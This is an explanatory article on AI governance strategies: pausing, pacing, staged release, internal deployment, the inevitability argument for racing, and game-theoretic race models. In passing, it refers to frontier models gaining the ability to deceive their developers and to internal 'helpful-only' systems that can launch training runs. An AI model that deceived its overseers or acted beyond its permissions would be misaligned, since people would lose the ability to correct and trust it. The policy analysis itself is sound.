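# Governance-first and capability-first strategies for advanced AI, and the argument that racing is inevitable

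## What do governance-first and capability-first mean?

A governance-first strategy for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means waiting to develop or deploy more powerful systems until a specified form of oversight works. A capability-first strategy means building and deploying them as fast as is practical, and adding oversight as problems appear. Oversight can mean a company's own safety tests, inspection by outsiders, or a government's power to block a model.

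Supporters of both strategies test their models, and most of them want powerful AI to exist eventually. They disagree about what should happen while nobody yet knows whether a system is safe. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Two years later, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the company was reversing that burden. Fortune (2025) reported his complaint that a new company post favoured releasing models unless incontrovertible evidence showed an immediate danger. The post, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, is worded more mildly. In it, the company writes that it balances capability against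 risk and leaves the hard cases to a separate framework.

The people in this dispute seldom use either label. The Future of Life Institute asks for a "pause", OpenAI defends "iterative deployment", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "pacing". The two strategies are best read as the ends of a range, with most participants somewhere in between. A company can also be strict about one step and relaxed about another, for instance by training a model as fast as it can but refusing to let anyone download it.

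### Frontier models, compute and recursive self-improvement

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, but the best models are now far more capable.

Compute is the calculation used to train or run a model and, by extension, the chips that perform it. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power. Compute is attractive as a basis for limits set in advance because a developer can estimate the size of a run before it starts, but can test the model's abilities only afterwards. Training produces weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

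Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. At the extreme, a system would design and develop its successor with no human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI has not reached that point, but that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. This matters to whether governance or capability should come first, because if each model speeds up work on the next, developers have less and less time to fix oversight between models, and much of the consequential use happens before any customer sees the system.

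### The points at which oversight can come first

"Oversight first" does not specify what oversight must come before. It could be any of at least five milestones, which differ in how much a developer can still undo after passing them.

| Point | What happens there | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer spends compute on a more capable model | Nearly everything: it can stop the run or delete the result |
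| Use inside the company | Staff and other AI systems put the model to work | The model, but not the research it has already sped up |
| Limited release | Selected outsiders get access | Access, one user at a time |
| General release | Anyone can use the model through an app or interface | Access, but not what users have already done with it |
| Publication of the weights | Anyone can download the model and run it | Nothing |

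The largest step in sharing a model is publishing its weights. A table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists sharing options from hosted apps, through programming interfaces that let outside software send requests to a model, to weights that users run on their own computers. With an app or an interface, the developer keeps the model and can monitor how people use it. The standard case for testing before publication, given in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is that if a model had expert skill in virology, its weights could help an untrained person engineer a catastrophic weapon, users could remove the safeguards, and no company could monitor them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also treats publication as irrevocable. The main controls left after publication are identity checks and usage monitoring by the platforms that distribute the model and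 the businesses that run it.

Use inside the company gets much less public attention. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that develop them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a working system available only within the organisation that built it, and explain why it can carry more risk than a product. Companies often give staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs, which no outside chatbot has. Internal use doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage and independent research that a public release does, so regulators depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

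The law covers this stage unevenly. Kwon and Casper found that a proposed US federal act on AI risk evaluation could not be enforced against a system that a company never released. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do address internal use, but neither defines key trigger terms such as "extensively". The European Union's rules appear to apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use, with an exemption for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research. A government could therefore require approval before every release and still not review a system until after the company had started using it internally.

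Whether governance or capability comes first matters for dangerous skills, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Anthropic knew before any general release that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at this. In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems. Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, and that the bottleneck in defence moved from finding flaws to patching them. Early discovery gave defenders a head start, but how much it helps depends on how quickly they can patch.

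If the skill had instead been discovered during a general release through the company's own interface, attackers would have had days or weeks of use, but Anthropic could have searched its logs, blocked requests of that kind or withdrawn the model. If it had been discovered after the weights were published, attackers would have kept the tool permanently, and defenders would have had to patch while under attack. In the actual case, Anthropic's research staff were already working with Mythos Preview in March, so the restriction came before release but after internal use had begun.

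### Pausing, pacing and regulating

A pause is a temporary stop to training or deploying more capable models. The 2023 letter, the best-known request for a pause, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, and liability for harm.

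The Future of Life Institute said the proposed pause would apply to a very small number of developers and would not affect most AI research or products already on the market. It conceded that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would get the competing companies to coordinate and would build political will for those measures.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei objects to the timing, arguing that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks studying current models is useful, and that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the danger. This counters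 the case for using a pause to do technical research. It is a much weaker objection to the letter's other purpose, setting up regulators and auditors, because that work never depended on having a deceptive model to examine.

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow, without halting development, so that safety work and oversight can keep up. One form is a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests that for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company should not use it to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of the effect from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all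 white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions from the group's own model, but they show that a rule can count as pacing and still leave development very fast.

Regulation is a broader term than governance-first, and it doesn't have to slow development. SB 53, as Kwon and Casper describe it, requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use and reports of incidents within 15 days. A developer can do both without slowing down. Regulation is governance-first only when a company must satisfy it before moving to the next step.

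Any of these measures can also be unilateral or joint. In unilateral restraint, one company or country holds back with no promise that others will. Anthropic says one laboratory could pause immediately, but this would mostly change who leads. A joint pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause on those terms. Employees of the leading companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

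### Five positions on the range

The strictest position is that nobody should build superhuman AI until its developers can show that they will control it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed the statement alongside Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Unlike the pause in the 2023 letter, the ban has no end date, and it would not restrict less capable AI.

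Amodei holds the next position, pacing with checks at each step. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, who are safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside the company. Under his proposal, the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, so his checks apply from the earliest points in the table. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible, then negotiate with China. But if China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing.

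Staged access is mainly about who may use a model, not how fast anyone should train the next one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers for open-weight models, in which developers share more as they demonstrate safety and hold back where there is a credible threat of misuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to Irene Solaiman's gradient from closed to open release and to Toby Shevlane's "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model behind an interface where it can monitor use and revoke permission. Those schemes leave the decision with the developer, but *MAIAM* would give it to regulators, which moves staged access somewhat closer to the governance-first end.

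Release and repair changes the default to deploying systems and fixing problems as they appear. OpenAI once expected human-level AI to arrive in a single leap, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, over fears of misuse. It now expects a continuous series of systems, with developers learning from each how to make the next one safe, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument depends on each system being similar enough to the last for those lessons to carry over, and on early mistakes being small enough to repair. OpenAI does accept some limits on release. It says it may restrict risky models to trusted users, and Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that it delayed the launch of its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen safeguards.

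Deliberate acceleration treats speed as a policy goal. Among governments, the Trump administration comes closest to this approach. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, an Axios report on a White House meeting with technology executives, Basu (2026) described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a journalist's wording, and it leaves some room for oversight, though only by the companies themselves.

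### From March 2023 to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a six-month pause on 22 March 2023, but no pause followed in those six months. EU duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, California enacted SB 53 on 29 September, the call to prohibit superintelligence appeared on 22 October, and New York's RAISE Act became law in December. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Its chief science officer said that such a pause "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). The employees' statement came out on 28 July, going by the date of *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Amodei published a three-step plan for pacing on 12 September, and at the end of that month six companies joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord on internal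 controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei published proposals for legislation on 30 November, and the AI Futures Project responded on 1 December that they did not go far enough.

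## What does the argument that racing is inevitable claim?

A common reply to any proposal to pause or pace AI is that somebody will build the technology at speed anyway. On this view, a company or country that holds back achieves nothing, or makes things worse by leaving the lead to others. This is the inevitability argument. People rarely set it out in full, but it usually has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI at some time.
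2. They will build it soon, whatever any one actor decides.
3. An actor that wants to influence the result must therefore develop at or near top speed and try to arrive before its rivals.
4. To keep up that speed, it must accept less safety than it would choose if it had no rivals.

The conclusion is that each company or country should race, and that none of them is to blame for the extra danger.

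Evidence for one premise of the argument does not establish the next. If machines can do the work and people keep wanting it done, AI will arrive eventually, but that doesn't establish when. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) compares the jump from "eventually" to "now" with reasoning that, since everyone dies someday, one might as well die today. Borretti proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years, so that anyone using the term has to name a period and defend it. Defending it requires a forecast, which depends on how much money, computing power and legal freedom developers will have. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay a waiting period would cause assumes that policy can change the date.

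Whether developers would have to race if advanced AI arrived early depends on how much worse it is to come second and on whether rivals would slow down if one developer did. Competing to be first also doesn't always mean neglecting safety. A developer with a six-month lead can spend two months on tests and still finish first. If the law requires every developer to run the same tests and regulators enforce it, nobody gains by skipping them.

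### Technological determinism

Technological determinism, in its strong form, is the view that technology follows a set course that human choices barely affect. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply this view to AI in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. They write that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", at least to a first approximation, and compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley and reaches the bottom even if people put up barriers.

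The argument's main evidence is parallel invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigated farming, cities laid out on grids, currency and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues think AI fits the pattern. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

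The rest of their case is economic. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of almost every job, so AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them, and any nation that refuses to replace workers with AI will fall far behind. They accept that societies have restrained some technologies, but they say this is easy only where a substitute exists, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. They also say the restraint on human cloning proves little because cloning's advantages would take decades to appear.

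Parallel invention is common. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes early collectors of such cases, who found at least six men claiming to have independently applied electricity to the railway. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, but concedes that convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history. The newsletter *Measure for Measure* also questions whether multiple discoveries prove inevitability. It distinguishes the claim that research will reach correct results given enough time and resources from the stronger claim that those results were fixed in advance.

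Lists of parallel inventions have two further weaknesses. They include only things that somebody invented, so they can't show how many feasible technologies nobody pursued. They also describe people who were free to work. If Hall had given up, Héroult's process would still have made aluminium cheap. This is good evidence that one inventor's withdrawal often changes little, but not evidence of what would have happened if France and the United States had both banned the work.

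In *Technocalvinism*, Drago gives examples of technologies that people could have used and didn't. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, although the Maya built raised limestone roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The Greeks built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. A determinist can answer that all of these became widespread in the end, but Drago objects that a theory with no time limit can't be wrong. The examples are strong evidence against the claim that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites, but much weaker evidence against the claim that useful technologies eventually prevail, particularly once societies have to compete with one another.

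Drago also notices that Barnett and colleagues narrow their position partway through, from technology in general to technologies that offer quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. Drago thinks this makes the theory untestable, because they can dismiss any technology that people held back from as not important enough. He is only partly right, because Barnett and colleagues do offer two criteria that someone could apply beforehand, namely how quickly the advantage appears and whether a substitute exists. Advanced AI seems to meet both. Even so, they claim only that efforts to prevent such a technology will fail. They write that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", which gives up the second premise and leaves the third and fourth without support.

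The essay therefore gives a different reason for hurrying, which is that full automation would be good and should come as soon as possible because it could bring medical cures and great wealth. Those benefits have to be weighed against the risks. The argument also assumes that people can change the date. The essay closes by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if their choices affect when AI arrives.

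The history of AI also suggests that the date depends on choices. Drago points out that Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. He also notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return. Most people at OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago concludes that decisions like these brought AI forward by decades. Nobody can check that figure, but it is hard to see how AI could have developed on the same schedule without those decisions. Drago also has a commercial interest, as co-founder of a company building AI meant to keep people economically useful.

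Borretti questions whether something can be inevitable when so few organisations can do it. By Borretti's count there are in effect two frontier companies, both in one city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance slightly and hire from the same small group of researchers. The count leaves out Google, which also competes at the frontier, but the general point holds. Barnett and colleagues were able to estimate the world's supply of AI computing power from one chip company's revenue, which suggests how few businesses a government would have to regulate. However, concentration helps joint restraint much more than unilateral restraint, because if one of two nearly level companies stops, the other can easily take its place. Borretti also notes that the leading companies adopted the same methods in the same years, which a determinist could count as another case of parallel invention.

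In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that anyone who says artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human ability across a range of tasks, is on the horizon must argue that intelligence without a biological basis is possible and recognisable, that past patterns will hold over the long term, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. To call AGI inevitable, one must be certain of all three. As an example of how badly long-range curves can mislead, they cite a sceptic, the forecaster Theodore Modis, who in 2005 fitted a curve that had internet use levelling off at about 72%. Use in the United States later reached about 92%.

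AI has advanced a great deal since Fisher and Severini wrote, and there is now much less reason to doubt that machines can do demanding intellectual work. But even if AGI has a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, an effort to prevent or postpone it might succeed. Only a 100% chance would rule out success, and nobody has evidence that AGI is certain.

Determinism is most convincing as a claim that a technology will eventually arrive. According to the summary in Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable*, the economist Matt Clancy takes the moderate position that a different history would have changed the timing, sequence and details of technological development, but would still have led to broadly similar kinds of technology. If that is right, a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would be very hard to sustain. But most governance-first proposals are about timing, sequence and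 details. They would require tests before release, defences before the matching attacks, and outside assessors before AI systems build their own successors. Someone can accept that AI will come eventually and still think it matters a great deal whether these safeguards come first.

### If we do not, someone else will

The replacement version of the argument is that if one developer stops, its rivals will do the work instead. It includes no claim about the course of history. Anthropic's founding rationale is a well-known example. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company says it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but that people must "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

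Most of that statement concerns research. Anthropic argues that many of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argues that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. It concludes that a safety-minded organisation has to build frontier models or have access to them. The company acknowledges that safety-motivated research could itself speed up dangerous technology.

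Replacement is more explicit in a later Anthropic text, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. The company describes its position there as a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave the frontier to developers less focused on safety. The blogger Dubach divides the founding thesis into two claims, one that powerful AI is coming anyway and another about competing on safety, and says the thesis depends on the second. This seems right, because the fact that AI was coming anyway would be no reason to join in if a careful laboratory at the frontier made nobody safer.

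Anthropic did not originally accept all four premises. In 2023 it thought rapid progress was likely, not certain, and it wanted to be at the frontier. But it rejected the idea that staying there required giving up safety, and it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also said that if nobody could make very advanced AI safe, its role would be to warn of the danger and help the world's institutions prevent such systems from being built. It has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that a pause would help nobody while competitors pressed ahead. Taken literally, that argument implies that competitors would replace everything Anthropic stopped doing.

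### How much would rivals replace?

A small calculation shows how strong that claim is. Let W be the amount by which a laboratory's work brings forward some dangerous capability. Let r be the share of that work that rivals would do in its place if it left. Its exit then removes

W − rW = (1 − r)W.

Suppose the laboratory would have brought the capability forward by ten months. If r is 0.8, its exit delays the capability by two months. If r is 0.95, the delay is about two weeks. Leaving has no effect on the date only if r is exactly 1. If rivals were hurrying because of the laboratory and relax once it has gone, r is negative and the delay is longer than ten months. If its departure makes them work so much harder that they more than replace its contribution, r is above 1 and the capability arrives sooner.

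Nobody has measured r for a frontier laboratory, but there is some evidence from one episode. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public release of capable chatbots by some months at most, which suggests a high r. However, a forum user debating Anthropic's 2023 statement guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If that guess is right, Anthropic sped up its rival just by building the model, and r for never building it would have been lower, perhaps negative.

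A laboratory's exit can change the date, and it may also change how carefully people develop AI and how many developers there are.

| What the laboratory affects | If rivals replace it fully (r = 1) | If they replace it only partly (r < 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The capability arrives on the same date | The capability arrives later |
| Care | Others take over all its safety work and caution | Development becomes less careful |
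| Number of actors | A new developer takes the vacant place | Fewer developers can cause an accident or block an agreement |

Leaving is completely futile only if r equals 1 in all three rows. Anthropic's case for staying instead requires rivals to be good substitutes for its work on capabilities but poor substitutes for its care. If they would replace both, neither leaving nor staying does any good. If they would replace neither, the company has to weigh the time gained by leaving against the safety work lost.

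Critics dispute how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals. One critic, whose post is discussed in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company's leaders of breaking or quietly abandoning safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation. The critic says prospective employees should regard Anthropic as an ordinary frontier laboratory. These charges come from a single person, but they challenge the right premise, because the less Anthropic differs from its rivals, the less safety would be lost if it left.

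The number of developers affects how much checking an agreement requires, because each party wants to know that every other party is complying. Five developers form ten pairs, four form six, and two form one. If a developer leaves and no newcomer replaces it, each of the others has one fewer rival to check.

Scarce talent also keeps r below 1, at least for a while. Drago reports that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another half billion. A company that could easily hire someone just as good would have no reason to pay that. An engineer with common skills is much easier to replace, so r varies by person as well as by company.

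The value of r also depends on who else leaves. Each of three equal laboratories might be right that the other two would take over its work. But stopping all three might still achieve something, because the work would then fall to developers further behind, with less money and fewer experienced staff. Replacement is therefore an argument against unilateral restraint, but its main implication for joint restraint is that the agreement has to cover anyone able to fill the gap.

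### Jonathan Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". One example in the authorised Polish translation (Glover 2003, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would otherwise take the job.

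Glover separates the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a tiny one. To test the second claim, he imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit feels innocent, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm builds up by degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of the total. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

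Lost time for safety research is a harm that adds up across developers. If ten laboratories together shorten the time available by twenty months, each has taken two months on average, even if nobody can trace which ones. Other harms have a sharp threshold, as in an election, where extra votes for the winner don't change the result. For example, once one developer has published the weights of a model with a dangerous skill, a second developer who publishes an equivalent model may add very little harm.

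Divisibility does not answer the weapons scientist's argument, because a replacement would do the whole job. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Put accurately, the question is what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally good candidate would otherwise take it, and the answer is again that nothing would change. Glover looks instead at side effects. The scientist could do useful research elsewhere, and refusing on principle may influence colleagues, whereas the other candidate, if rejected, would probably just complain about the job market. The scientist might also take the job and deliberately work slowly, to keep out someone keener, but Glover warns that constant deception at work is hard to keep out of the rest of the scientist's life.

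Glover admits that side effects do not always settle the case, since a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, summarizes his view as holding that an action isn't wrong if it would genuinely make no difference. Glover therefore accepts the replacement argument in principle but makes it much harder to use in practice. He remarks that a refusal by someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously. A leading AI company is similarly prominent, and governments, investors and its own staff would notice if it stopped.

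Drago takes a stricter line, comparing people who blame their incentives with people who say they were only following orders. This is close to what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it but doubts that it is a good guide to action, because one person's refusal to do wrong may harm others. Applied to AI, his objection supports Anthropic only if the company's presence makes the outcome safer.

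### Can believing it make it true?

Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. For example, when people start to sell a currency, confidence falls, so more people sell. Fisher and Severini describe something similar in AI. They trace it to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would do whatever it took to be first to build superintelligent machines, because they had so much to gain. Companies and states that believe AGI is certain spend heavily to get there first, which makes AGI more likely. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term coined by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote on parallel discovery.

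Saying that automation is inevitable could help bring it about by attracting recruits. Drago says Mechanize tells engineers that automation is certain because the company needs their help to achieve it, and that people whose cause was truly inevitable would have nothing to do. That last claim is too strong, since people can expect something to happen and still want it sooner. But engineers who accept the message and join do make automation arrive earlier.

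Belief in inevitability can also narrow what people ask for. Borretti says it leads executives to think they must build AI first and leads safety researchers to look for ways to live with superintelligence rather than prevent it. That claim is too sweeping, given how many people signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but there is some evidence for a milder version. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic and many other safety advocates had asked for modest measures, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. He said these were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible", and that clearer evidence of AI's power and risks had since changed the situation. These advocates may have judged the politics correctly. Even so, when the most worried advocates ask only for what seems achievable, legislators hear less demand for anything stronger.

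None of this shows that the belief is false. The economic rewards of automation would attract developers even if nobody thought it inevitable, so whether it eventually arrives doesn't depend much on the belief. How soon it arrives depends on the belief more, because companies hurry partly in response to what they expect others to do. Similarly, a person who sells a collapsing currency because everyone else is selling has judged the situation correctly, since holding on alone would lose money. But the same person might keep the currency if there were good reason to think others would too.

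## Does competition make racing the rational choice?

A simple game between two companies shows when racing is the rational choice and when it isn't. Each company decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pace or to race. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Without any danger, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival paces, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

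Now suppose that each company that races has a chance p of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The chance of survival is 1 − p with one racer and (1 − p)² with two, and multiplying the payoffs by it gives what each company can expect. Against a rival that paces, racing pays if

4(1 − p) > 3, which means p < 1/4.

Against a rival that races, racing pays if

2(1 − p)² > 1 − p, which means p < 1/2.

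| Risk from each racer (p) | Both pace | One races (racer, rival) | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 each | 3.6, 0.9 | 1.62 each | Both race |
| 40% | 3 each | 2.4, 0.6 | 0.72 each | Both pace, or both race |
| 60% | 3 each | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.32 each | Both pace |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. When p is below 1/4, only mutual racing is stable and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1/4 and 1/2, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable. This is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to pace if its rival does and races only if it expects the rival to race. Above 1/2, only mutual pacing is stable, because racing is so dangerous that a company does better to pace even if its rival races.

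In an assurance game, the right choice for a company depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pace. If p is 30%, the company should pace if it puts that likelihood above 58%. If p is 40%, the threshold falls to 17%.

The results change if a second racer adds no risk. Survival is then 1 − p whether one company races or both do. A company whose rival races expects 2(1 − p) from racing and 1 − p from pacing, so racing is better at every p below 1. Mutual pacing is still stable when p is above 1/4, but mutual racing is stable at every p. At a risk of 90%, two racing companies would expect 0.2 each instead of the 3 they would get if both paced, and neither could do better by slowing down alone.

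This version of the game applies when the danger depends only on the most advanced system anywhere, so a company just behind the leader adds no risk. The original version applies when each company's system could cause a disaster on its own. Formal models of AI races give different results partly because they assume different kinds of danger, and partly because only some let companies respond to each other.

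### The 2016 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that later work on AI races usually builds on or disputes. It first appeared as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, then in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

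Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for three levels of knowledge. With a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

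Surprisingly, knowledge raises the risk of disaster. When the teams know everything, the runner-up can see how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the danger. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. When no team knows its position, giving up some safety only slightly raises a team's chance of winning, and two teams may decide against it.

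The last premise of the inevitability argument is that competitors must accept less safety than they would choose without rivals. The zeros in the table are cases where this doesn't happen. Two teams that regard each other's success as a disaster still take every precaution, because skill counts for enough and neither knows who is ahead. But the model can't support the argument's other premises, because it assumes that somebody always builds the AI and that no team can stop, slow down or respond to what another team does.

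### Stopping where a rival can see it

In the worked game, a company that paces cannot show its rival that it has done so. Suppose instead that one company chooses first and the other sees the choice. If p is above 1/4, the second company's best reply to pacing is to pace, so the first company can secure a payoff of 3 by pacing. This holds even in the version where a second racer adds no risk. Mutual racing was stable there only because neither company could influence the other.

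In *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, develop this idea into a full model. Two companies advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and neither can restart after stopping. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so once both companies have stopped, they keep their profits and face no further risk.

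A company whose rival has stopped compares how fast further development would raise its profits with how likely that development is to end them. If another month would permanently raise profits by 5%, the company continues if the risk of disaster that month is 3% and stops if it is 6%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when companies see each other's decisions immediately, the frontier never goes beyond the point where these two rates are equal for equally advanced companies. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop, will have nothing to gain by continuing alone, and will stop too.

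They also prove that the frontier goes at least as far as a company would take it if its rival made no progress. In one of their examples, where technology lowers production costs, that minimum is 0.511 on their scale and the maximum is 0.588, so rivalry adds at most about 15% to how far the technology goes.

However, the maximum may be much too high for everyone else, because the companies count a disaster only as lost profit. If development raises a company's profits at a rate of 50% a year, the company will keep developing until the chance of disaster reaches about 39% a year.

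Slow detection makes stopping riskier. In another example, if the unit of time is read as a year, disaster strikes after one year of racing on average. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing until disaster is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never notices is worth 0.74. Companies can keep racing forever only if they take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. If they notice sooner, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they go too far before stopping. The shorter the delay in noticing, the smaller this overshoot.

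Fifteen years is a very lenient requirement because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example. Even a small chance that the rival will notice in time is therefore worth taking. If the danger were milder or the gain from staying ahead were larger, companies would need to detect a stop sooner.

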